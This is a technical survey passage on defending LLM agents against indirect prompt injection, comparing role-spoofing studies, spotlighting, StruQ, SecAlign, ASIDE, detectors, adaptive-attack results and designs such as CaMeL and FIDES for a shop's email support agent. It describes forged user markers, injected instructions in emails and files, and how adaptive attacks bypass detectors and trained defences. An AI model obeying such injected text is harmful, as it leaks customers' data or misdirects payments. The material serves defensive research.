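In principle, models should be able to identify each speaker easily by looking only at the real markers, because with most models only the chat template can create them. If an email contains characters that look like a marker, the tokenizer turns them into ordinary tokens.

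*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) found that current models don't reliably rank instructions by source. They also rely on writing style, meaning and imitation markers. An earlier study, ChatInject, showed that forged markers could make injections more effective. To measure how often models treated a forged user message like a real one, Edelman and colleagues gave each model the same hostile tasks twice in AgentDojo's office workspace, first as genuine user requests and then in tool results that imitated a user.

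| Model | Carried out for a real user | Carried out for a forged user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

The models often refused even genuine users because some of the tasks were plainly malicious. When all the tasks were ordinary, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar, the forgery succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

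These rates are much higher than the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 with up to 15 attempts. One reason may be that Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result, while many real tools remove or alter suspicious ones.

He and his colleagues also tried forged markers, with far less success. The method achieved none of their 13 goals in five of the six coding agents, and three in the sixth, Gemini CLI. But these attacks required the agent to run visibly malicious code, and a model that would refuse such a request from a real user would probably also refuse it from a forged one. The support agent more closely resembles the tests with ordinary tasks, since it normally looks up orders and emails the details.

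Training against one kind of forgery may not help with another. Edelman and colleagues found that training a small artificial model to resist imitations of a user's style made it more vulnerable to forged markers. They also trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitations of style, but forged markers still worked against it.

Frameworks could remove imitation markers from tool results before the model receives them, but other forgeries would remain. Ye and colleagues found that a plain sentence attributing the text to the user could make a model's internal activations resemble those for real user text. Edelman and colleagues propose using such activations for detection. A framework tracks which text came from a tool, so it could raise an alarm when the model appears to classify part of that text as the user's. This method works only for models whose activations the developer can read.

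### Is a learned ranking a security boundary?

Training a language model to rank instructions by source only teaches it to prefer some sources to others, and nothing outside the model enforces that preference. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, raised this objection, arguing that such training tries to impose a separation the technology lacks.

Experiments suggest why the preference can fail. Edelman and colleagues point out that a model can identify roles almost perfectly in its training data by several methods, including unreliable ones such as judging by style, and that ordinary training does not favor the reliable method. Kaya and colleagues describe a similar weakness in how developers test models. Developers usually assume that hostile text will arrive under a low-ranking role, but an application error can label it "system" and give it the highest authority. Good test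 results with correct labels do not guarantee that a model will resist hostile text when the label is wrong.

A defence can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. In the tests with paid attackers, training GPT-5-Mini cut the attackers' success rate per attempt from 1.5% to 0.4%, or from about one success in 67 attempts to one in 250. An attacker who has to send the shop hundreds of emails is easier to notice. The training left the model's science score unchanged, although people liked its chat answers somewhat less.

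*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* offers further support, although it trains models on their own failures instead of teaching them to rank roles. Wang and colleagues reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 7.59% to 1.26% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.97% to 1.05% for Qwen3-8B, and report that the agents remained competitive on legitimate tasks. On another benchmark, an attacker trained to find new weaknesses had a final success rate below 20%.

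The objection is decisive if the shop would rely on the ranking alone to protect its customers' data, because one successful attempt among many is enough to leak it. It matters less if the worst outcome is a strange reply that an employee can correct. Wallace and colleagues thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and they described training as a complement to safeguards outside the model, such as asking a user to approve an action.

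## Marking and separating data inside the model's input

A model trained to rank roles must still identify which words came from outside, and a few control tokens are often its only reliable clue. Several methods aim to make each word's origin clearer. Some change only the text a developer sends, while others retrain the model or change how it represents words internally. Detectors instead try to block hostile text before the model reads it.

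### Marking the text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposed three ways to mark untrusted text, together called spotlighting. In each, the system prompt describes the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. The table shows the sentence "My parcel is late." under each method.

| Method | What the model receives |
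|---|---|
| Delimiters | «My parcel is late.» |
| Interleaved markers (datamarking) | My^parcel^is^late. |
| Encoding in base64 | TXkgcGFyY2VsIGlzIGxhdGUu |

Delimiters mark only the beginning and end of the passage. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole passage. Encoding rewrites the passage in a form that looks nothing like ordinary language but that a capable model can decode.

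Hines and his team at Microsoft tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, about 60% of the attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents. A warning in the system prompt made little difference, and delimiters cut the success rate by about half. In a similar test, datamarking reduced the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. The models date from 2023, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the ranking of the three methods is informative.

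Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered the scores because the model made mistakes when it decoded the text, although GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Base64 also makes text about a third longer, which raises the cost of every call.

Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters alone, since an attacker who knows them can include a false end delimiter. Simple datamarking also fails on text without spaces, which receives no marks. They suggest putting the markers at random positions and choosing a new marker for each request. An attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing a marker of k characters drawn from a set of N, or 1 in 3.2 million for five characters drawn from a set of 20.

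A random marker makes the boundary hard to forge, but the model may still follow instructions inside the marked text. Google inserted markers every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's defences, concludes that the markers helped mainly by breaking the attacker's words into unusual tokens. If so, part of the protection comes from garbling the attack, and the markers may do little to help the model identify where the text came from.

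### Training on separate channels

Sizhe Chen is the first author of three papers on training models to keep instructions and data apart. The earliest describes StruQ, a system inspired by parameterised queries, the standard fix for SQL injection. In StruQ, an application supplies its instruction and its data as two separate inputs, and a front end combines them in a fixed format.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reserves five new tokens for this format. One opens each part of the input, three name the parts (instruction, data and response), and one replaces the colon. The front end deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of these tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one forbidden string can join the two halves of another.

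Outsiders therefore can't produce a real separator, but the model still has to learn what the separators mean. The researchers took a public collection of instructions with sample answers and changed it as follows:

- They left half of the examples as they were, so that the model would stay useful.
- In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the data.
- In the remaining quarter, they added a fake answer to the data and then another instruction, with imitation separators around them.

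Examples without data stayed unchanged, even those in the last two groups. The correct answer was always a response to the real instruction, not the added one.

StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less on two small models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, and hardly changed their utility. Optimised attacks, in which a program searches for wording that works on a particular model, succeeded more often. The strongest one, which used the model's gradients, still succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama, down from 97%.

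#### SecAlign's preference pairs

StruQ trains the model to give the right answer without showing it the wrong one. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is not enough, because a model can write an enormous number of different replies, and making one good reply more likely does little to make a particular bad reply less likely.

SecAlign trains on triples, each containing an input, a desirable reply and an undesirable reply. In one example from the paper, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data reads "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?" The desirable reply is a function that tests for prime numbers, and the undesirable reply is that dinosaurs are extinct. A program can assemble these triples from an ordinary training set, because the undesirable reply is the set's sample answer to the inserted question.

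Training then minimises this loss, a standard formula from a method called direct preference optimisation:

L = −log σ(β[g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)]), where g(y) = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is the input with the injection, y⁺ is the desirable reply and y⁻ is the undesirable one. The probability of a reply y is π(y | x) under the model being trained and π₀(y | x) under a frozen copy from before training. So g(y) measures how much more or less likely training has made the reply. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets how strongly the loss responds to this change.

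When training starts, the two models are identical, so both values of g are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that training leaves the desirable reply as likely as before but makes the undesirable one e²⁰ times less likely, a factor of almost 500 million. The difference between the two values of g is then 20, multiplying by β gives 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. Such large factors are normal because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. The comparison with the frozen copy also helps keep the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

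On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the strongest optimised attacks succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the rates were 89%, 27% and 1%. SecAlign stopped all the handwritten attacks and did not reduce the models' general usefulness. But the attacks only tried to make the models print a specific word, and the models had no tools.

#### Meta SecAlign and agents

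SecAlign worked poorly for agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that applying it to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B reduced the share of AgentDojo's user tasks the model completed from 59.8% to 6.2%.

This happened because SecAlign's training examples always had the injection at the end, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in the input, wherever it came from. In one AgentDojo task, the system message contains several instructions, and the user then asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. Because the user's request came last, a model trained this way ignored it and returned an empty answer.

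Meta SecAlign changes the training by putting about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and by using the original model's own replies, rather than an outdated model's, as the sample answers. It also gives untrusted data its own message role. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

| Test | No defence | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, user tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
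| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent, attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| WASP, web navigation tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |

SecAlign's perfect score against attacks on AgentDojo is weak evidence that the defense works, because the agent did almost nothing. Meta SecAlign came with a large rise in utility, but other models showed no such gain. The undefended model often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated calls in a loop, and the new training happened to remove those faults.

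A later version of the paper adds results for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from April 2026. Meta SecAlign reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2%, while utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%. Meta SecAlign therefore also works on a recent model, at least against attacks not designed to bypass it.

### Changing how the model represents data

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same embedding in the shop's instructions as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer from the surrounding text which source the word came from. Two methods encode the source in the embedding.

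ISE adds a learned vector, called a segment embedding, to every token's embedding, with a different vector for each kind of source. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, by splitting it into pairs of numbers and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their original embeddings. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no values for the model to learn, but the model needs further training to use the difference.

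The researchers trained six open models (7 to 13 billion parameters) on ordinary instructions, with no attack examples. They compared ASIDE and segment embeddings with a baseline in which special tokens and a prompt marked the data. The table gives the average attack success rate on four tests of indirect injection.

| Test | Marked text only | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
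| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ's tests, attacks of a familiar form | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ's tests, attacks of an unfamiliar form | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

The averages hide large differences between models. On the familiar attacks, ASIDE reduced the rate from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. A rotation gives the model information about a token's source, but the model may not learn to use that information.

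Zverev and colleagues also used a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens inside Llama 3.1 8B. At the first layer, it did so perfectly with both segment embeddings and ASIDE. In later layers, its accuracy with segment embeddings fell to roughly that of the baseline, but its accuracy with ASIDE stayed higher. In another experiment, they gave the injected words in an ASIDE model the embeddings of instructions, without changing the words themselves. The model obeyed the injections almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself caused some of the resistance.

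Many attacks still succeed against ASIDE, and it was tested only on single exchanges. An agent's run has many steps, and some of the text it handles is not clearly instructions or data. For example, a summary that one agent writes for another mixes the model's own words with text from outside sources, so someone would have to decide whether to treat it as data and rotate its embeddings.

### Detectors and guardrails

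A detector reads a text and estimates whether it contains an injection. The workflow can then stop, remove the suspicious passage or ask a person to review it. Several detectors, including Protect AI's, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small language models fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. Others, such as PromptArmor, ask a separate general model whether the data contains an injection (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*).

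A detector that receives only one piece of text lacks the context to classify it, since even a malicious request for an order's details can look routine in a shop's mailbox.

False alarms also create extra work. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a month, ten of them hostile, and a detector catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the honest emails. An employee would then have to check about 109 emails to find nine attacks. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the work but let more attacks through.

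#### What each framework can inspect

n8n has a Guardrails node, which checks a text and sends it along one branch if it passes and another if it fails. Some of its checks look for fixed patterns, such as keywords, secret keys or web addresses. Its check for jailbreak attempts relies on a language model that the user connects.

The Guardrails node can inspect only the text the workflow passes through it. If each new email starts the workflow, the shop can put the node between the mail trigger and the agent. But if the agent fetches the mail with a Gmail sub-node, the email goes straight back to the agent, and a Guardrails node elsewhere in the workflow never receives it. The shop could instead build a separate workflow that fetches and checks the mail, and attach that workflow to the agent as a tool.

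CrewAI's task guardrails check the output of a task before the next task uses it. The developer writes the check either as a Python function or as a description that a model applies. If one agent summarises the mail and another writes the replies, a guardrail on the first task inspects the summary, not the email. It could keep a suspicious summary from the second agent, but it can't undo anything the first agent has already done with its tools. To screen the email itself, the developer can call a detector in the email tool's code before the tool returns its result.

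LangChain's middleware is the most flexible of the three because it can run before the agent starts, around each model call and around each tool call. A developer can pass every tool result through a detector before the model reads it. LangChain also supplies middleware that finds personal data such as email addresses and card numbers. This could catch a leaked card number, but it can't determine whether a delivery address in a reply belongs to the customer or to somebody else.

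### What happens when attackers adapt

Most of the rates so far come from attacks that predate the defence, or from general search programs that nobody had adjusted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, designed for each defence and given plenty of computing time. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

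They used four kinds of attacker:

- a program that used the model's gradients to choose tokens
- a language model that reinforcement learning trained to write better attacks
- a search program that kept the most successful texts and had a language model vary them
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition

Not every attacker faced every defence. Two of the 12 defences were meant only to stop jailbreaks, and both failed in at least 96% of cases. The table gives the results for the other ten, which concern prompt injection.

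| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the input | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate channels | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the right reply | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect hostile text | Over 90% each |
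| PIGuard | Detects hostile text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Before attacks were adapted to the defences, they succeeded on AgentDojo in as few as 1% of cases with spotlighting and with Prompt Sandwiching, and in 2% with Meta SecAlign. StruQ reported success rates of at most 2% for handwritten attacks, but also found that an optimised attack could succeed much more often. Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks in its original tests.

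People were the most effective attackers. On a selection of scenarios that both the participants and the search program tried, the program succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, but these are counts, not success rates, so they do not show which defense is harder to beat.

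Many of the texts that got past the detectors presented the attacker's task as a routine step or a company rule, much like the notices that worked in joe-b-security's tests and the repair step in veganmosfet's. A detector strict enough to block these texts would also block many genuine notices. Attacks on Prompt Sandwiching often made the malicious task look like something the agent had to do before it could fulfill the user's request, so repeating that request did not help.

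#### How much the result means for a shop

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not what resources that would take. Their search program received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, but a stranger emailing a shop would not see those scores. The tests also used different benchmarks and models, so the results in the table can't be used to rank the defences.

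Ji and colleagues defend testing with standard attack texts by arguing that real attackers usually have little computing power and know little about their target. Scans of live websites have found only crude instructions, which supports this for now. But Ji's team also studied why defences failed and wrote attacks to exploit those weaknesses. One of these attacks raised the success rate almost fivefold against some defences that rely on a model's judgement. An attacker can also download an open detector and practise against it privately, so the lack of feedback from the shop gives little protection.

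Marking and detectors seem to stop careless attacks with little overhead, but they probably can't be relied on against a determined attacker. Nasr's team also considers detectors useful as one part of a defence, but found that combining several did not stop the adaptive attacks.

#### Newer tests

Later results for trained models are similar. Chen and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign and found that an optimised attack with access to the model's gradients succeeded in 47.1% of cases on the 70B model, compared with 98.1% without the defence. They state that prompt injection is not solved. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) also reports breaking defences based on fine-tuning with attacks that take account of the model's architecture.

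Meta SecAlign also did badly in the tests in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*. Wang and colleagues report that an attacker trained with reinforcement learning succeeded against it in more than 60% of cases, compared with less than 20% against their own model.

Researchers are also trying to train models on stronger attacks. Chen and colleagues mention two 2026 successors to Meta SecAlign: SecPO, which uses adversarial training, and SecOPD, which is for models that reason before they answer. They add that an adaptive attack hidden in images succeeded against the Meta SecAlign version of Qwen3.6-27B. A defence trained only on text may therefore not protect an n8n agent that receives customers' photographs.

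*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scans an application's code for ways data could leak and fixes the riskiest ones. The program rewrites prompts, cleans text passed between components, and restricts which tools an agent can use and with what arguments. In tests on five applications built with CrewAI and LangGraph, these changes stopped every leak from basic attacks and 91% of leaks from more forceful manipulation.

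These results are encouraging because the method needs no access to the model. But the program combines changes to the prompts with limits enforced in code, so we can't tell from the headline figures how much the prompt changes contributed. The program also generates the attacks for its own tests, which is convenient for developers but doesn't replace testing by an attacker who studies the repaired application.

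### What works with a hosted model

Most users of CrewAI, LangGraph and n8n call a model that runs on its provider's servers, so they can change what they send but not the model.

| Method | What has to change | Available with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | The text and the system prompt | Yes |
| Detectors | The workflow around the model | Yes |
| StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign | The model's training and its input format | Only if the provider does it |
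| Segment embeddings and ASIDE | The model's training and its first step of processing | Only if the provider does it |

In CrewAI and LangGraph, an email is easiest to mark in the tool that fetches it. CrewAI's own reminders about using tools then stay outside the marked text, so the model can still follow them. In n8n, an expression can add markers as it pastes the email into the prompt field. If a Gmail sub-node fetches the email, the user needs the same kind of separate workflow as for the Guardrails node. A workflow that uses both a detector and encoding should run the detector first, since many detectors would not recognise the encoded text.

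A developer who runs an open model has more options. Meta has released Meta SecAlign models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which need no additional processing at run time. They protect only data that arrives in the role reserved for it, so the developer must check that the framework uses that role. CrewAI's text-based loop puts tool results in an assistant message, where they would not be protected. ASIDE requires more work, because the software that serves the model has to track the source of every token and rotate the embeddings of those that are data.

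### When the task depends on the data

All these methods work best when the model should process a text without acting on it. A model that summarises an email can safely ignore every instruction in it. Spotlighting's sample prompts cover this kind of task and tell the model never to obey anything in the document.

The support agent can't follow such a rule because the shop wants it to act on some instructions in untrusted data, such as a customer's message saying "Please send the replacement to my new address". A strict rule would block this request, and a looser one would leave the model to decide which requests to accept. Several defences failed on AgentDyn's legitimate tasks for the same reason.

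Training can reduce part of the problem by making models better at handling text that only looks like an instruction. When Chen and colleagues asked models to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the Meta SecAlign model did so correctly in 78.9% of cases and the original model in 19.8%. But they acknowledge that their method does not protect an agent that has to decide for itself which part of its input to follow.

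An attacker may not need to inject an instruction. In the AgentDojo task about the landlord's notice, the agent has to take the new rent from a file. Someone who could edit the file could write in a higher amount, and an agent that separated instructions from data perfectly would still pay it. Marking an email as data also doesn't show whether the order the sender asks about is theirs.

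## Designs that keep untrusted data from choosing actions

Even with training, marking and filtering, a model that has read a hostile email still chooses the agent's next action. Several newer designs remove that choice. A model still reads the email, but ordinary code limits what the agent can do afterwards, regardless of the email's content.

### The guarantee

Developers can state the goal of these designs without listing any attacks. Let r be everything the agent may trust, such as the shop's instructions and its request to answer new mail. Let u be the untrusted data, such as the text of the emails. A(r, u) is the sequence of tool calls the agent then makes, including their arguments, and P(r) is the set of sequences that the shop's policy permits for that request. The agent meets the guarantee if:

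A(r, u) ∈ P(r), for every possible u

Because a model's output is partly random, this has to hold for every output the model might produce.

The strictest policy permits only one sequence for each request, so changing the email can't change anything the agent does, a property security researchers call non-interference. This policy is too strict for the shop, because a useful reply depends on which parcel the customer asks about. A more practical policy would permit any sequence in which the agent looks up one of the sender's orders and then sends the sender one reply.

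If code enforces the policy correctly, the agent never carries out a forbidden action, however many emails an attacker sends. But the attacker can still influence which of the permitted sequences of actions the agent carries out.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also consider full non-interference too restrictive for protecting secrets. Under non-interference, an agent that had read anything confidential could hardly call any tool whose effects an outsider might observe, because even the choice of tool could reveal something. They settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker property that controls where the confidential data itself goes, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's tool calls.

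### Willison's two models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model can use tools, and only the quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. An ordinary program called the controller sits between them. It stores untrusted text in variables and gives the privileged model only the variable names. The assistant would handle a request to summarize the latest email as follows.

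1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as $VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that $VAR1 exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

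Instructions in the email can corrupt the summary, but they never reach the model that has the tools. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the model with the tools.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the design. An attacker could also use the summary to persuade the user to copy private data into a website.

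The design has another weakness, which Willison did not notice at the time. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. If an attacker can write in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without having read any of the attacker's text.

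### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, addresses this weakness with a system called CaMeL. CaMeL keeps the two models but replaces the controller with an interpreter that records where each value came from. To explain it, Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

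1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts an address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return an email address, not free text.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
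5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the user.

A hostile email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finishes writing the program before the agent opens the email. The email can still change the address, so the policy check is needed. The tags, which the paper calls capabilities, can also record who may read a piece of data, so a policy can stop the agent from sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

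Dividing the work this way can also protect privacy. Since the quarantined model only extracts data, it can be a small model that runs on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model then never receives the emails.

#### What CaMeL costs

Ji and colleagues measured how many of AgentDojo's user tasks GPT-4o completed with and without CaMeL, when there was no attack.

| Environment | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with CaMeL |
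|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Banking | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 57.1% |
| All tasks | 80.4% | 59.8% |

Ji and colleagues blame the fixed program for much of this loss, since the agent can't change its plan after reading something unexpected. CaMeL also took about three and a half times as long per task, although it used 37% fewer tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes similar delays to the extra steps of writing the program, interpreting it, rewriting it after errors, and calling the quarantined model for untrusted results.

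In tests by Ji and colleagues, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 15.6% to 1.2%. They switched off the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration, which presumably include the policies, so their figures describe the fixed program and the quarantined model more than the complete system. With policies on, fewer attacks should succeed, but the system might also block some legitimate tasks.

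*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favourable, describing CaMeL's performance on legitimate tasks as comparable to an undefended agent's, but that doesn't match the results for travel and Slack. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. With these defences, the models completed about 26% to 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, so newer models have not removed the problem.

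### FIDES and other designs

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop but labels all the data in it. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For the shop, a text that combined two customers' orders would have no customer on its list of readers, so the agent could not send it to either of them.

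FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. A policy can require that only trusted data influenced the choice of an important action, and that every recipient is allowed to read what the agent sends. If reading a tool result would make the agent's context untrusted, FIDES hides that result in a variable, as Willison's controller does. The planning model can still read trusted results directly, such as a stock count from the shop's own database.

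FIDES also accounts for how much information an answer can contain. If the planner asks the quarantined model whether an email is a complaint, the answer can only be yes or no. An attacker may control that answer, but one bit can't carry an instruction to look up somebody's order. A policy could therefore accept a yes or no from an untrusted email where it would reject free text.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against all the designs that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent loop when using GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. It has this advantage because it hides untrusted results, whereas the policies bar a basic loop from important actions for the rest of the run once it reads one untrusted email. Without the policies, FIDES's added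 mechanisms reduced utility by 6.3%.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) collects simpler designs and applies them to ten example applications, from an assistant for operating system functions to software engineering agents. In one pattern, context minimisation, the system removes text once it no longer needs it. Willison summarises an example in which a car dealer's chatbot turns a customer's request into a database query, then deletes the request, including any demand for a discount, before it writes the answer.

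### Rebuilding the support agent

The shop doesn't need a model to plan its workflow, because the steps for answering an email about an order are nearly always the same. A developer could write the program once:

```
email  = get_next_email()
topic  = quarantined_model("What is this about?", email,
                           one_of=["delivery", "return", "other"])
number = quarantined_model("Which order number does it give?", email,
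                           type=integer)
if topic == "other":
    pass_to_employee(email)
else:
    order = get_order(number, owner=email.sender)
    text  = quarantined_model("Write a reply", email, order)
    send_email(to=email.sender, body=text)
```

If the hostile email asks for a different customer's order, the quarantined model can at worst return that order's number. The get_order function then finds that the order doesn't belong to the sender and returns nothing. Even if the model that writes the reply follows all of the email's instructions, it has no other customer's data to include and can't choose the recipient.

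The ownership check, which involves no AI, provides much of the protection. Unit 42's investment assistant leaked transactions because its database tool lacked such a check. The sender's address has to come from the mail system, not from the text of the email, and the mail system should confirm that the address is genuine. If an attacker could forge a customer's address, the reply would still go to the customer, so the order details would stay private. But the attacker could influence the wording of the reply and make the shop send the customer a misleading message.

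The email can influence this program in four ways: it can cause the program to send the message to an employee, determine which of the sender's orders is selected, make the lookup fail, or change the wording of the reply. A policy that permits only those variations would satisfy the formula.

CaMeL works only if the plan doesn't come from untrusted input. If a developer connected it to an n8n workflow that pastes each email into the prompt field, the privileged model would write its program from an attacker's instructions. A public chat window has the same problem. In both cases, the developer would have to write the plan instead.

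#### Approximations in the three frameworks

LangGraph can reproduce most of this directly. One node calls a model without tools, which reads the email and writes the topic and order number to separate fields of the state. The following nodes are ordinary functions that look up the order and send the reply, and fixed edges set their sequence. The developer must keep the email out of any message list that a later model with tools will read. A conditional edge may depend on the topic if the code accepts only the listed values. Ordinary code made such choices in joe-b-security's LangGraph workflow, which protected it from the planted document.

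In CrewAI, a developer could give the email to a reading agent with no tools and leave the order lookup and the reply to another agent. Injected instructions can still reach the second agent, because CrewAI adds the reading agent's output to the next task. SPLX's attack on LangManus got past a similar separation between agents. The reading agent should return only a topic and a number, and a Python guardrail should reject anything else. The developer should also turn off delegation so that the reading agent can't assign work to the agent with the tools.

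n8n users can put a model without tools after the mail trigger and require its answer in a fixed structure. Ordinary nodes then check the answer, look up the order and send the reply. The recipient field should contain an expression that copies the sender's address from the trigger, not a $fromAI() value that the model fills in. The structure has to be narrow, because a field called "summary" can hold an instruction as easily as an unstructured answer can.

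Unlike CaMeL, these versions don't track where a value came from. They are safe only as long as every connection in the workflow maintains the separation. A colleague could later break it by pasting the email's subject line into another agent's prompt.

### What an attacker can still change

In the rebuilt workflow, a hostile customer could still make the reply promise a refund. Only that customer would see the promise, but the shop might have to honour or dispute it. The shop could avoid this by using a fixed template and having code insert the delivery date. Such replies would be safer but less helpful when a customer asks something unusual.

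Values matter more when an agent handles money. Ji and colleagues describe how CaMeL handled AgentDojo's task about the landlord's notice. The program had the quarantined model extract the new rent and the landlord's account number, then scheduled a payment to that account. The attacker's text replaced the account number, so the agent made the kind of payment the user wanted, but to the wrong person. A policy requiring a known recipient could have stopped this, but Ji and colleagues had switched off manual configuration, so the case is better evidence of the need for policies than of a flaw in the complete design.

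IsolateGPT, another system that plans before it reads, failed in a similar way. A user wanted to refund 10.00 to a friend, and the plan allowed the agent to read recent transactions and then send money. One transaction contained an instruction to pay a different account. The model that read it tried to send 100.00 to the attacker, and IsolateGPT allowed the call because sending money was in the plan.

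Ji and colleagues also tested attacks that deliberately use permitted tools. They had a language model rewrite AgentDojo's injected tasks to use tools that the user's own task would probably need. For example, if the user was working with cloud files, the attack put stolen emails in a shared file instead of sending them by email. The attack success rate against CaMeL doubled, but only from 0.95% to 1.90%. Another language model judged the outcomes.

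#### Leaks in the separation

A faulty implementation can also let untrusted text reach the planner. In one of Ji and colleagues' tests, CaMeL had to book a restaurant based on its rating. The planner's program tried to convert a review into a number. The conversion failed, and the error message contained the review, including an instruction to book a hotel. CaMeL returned the error to the planner so that it could repair the program. The planner followed the instruction and added a hotel booking to the new version.

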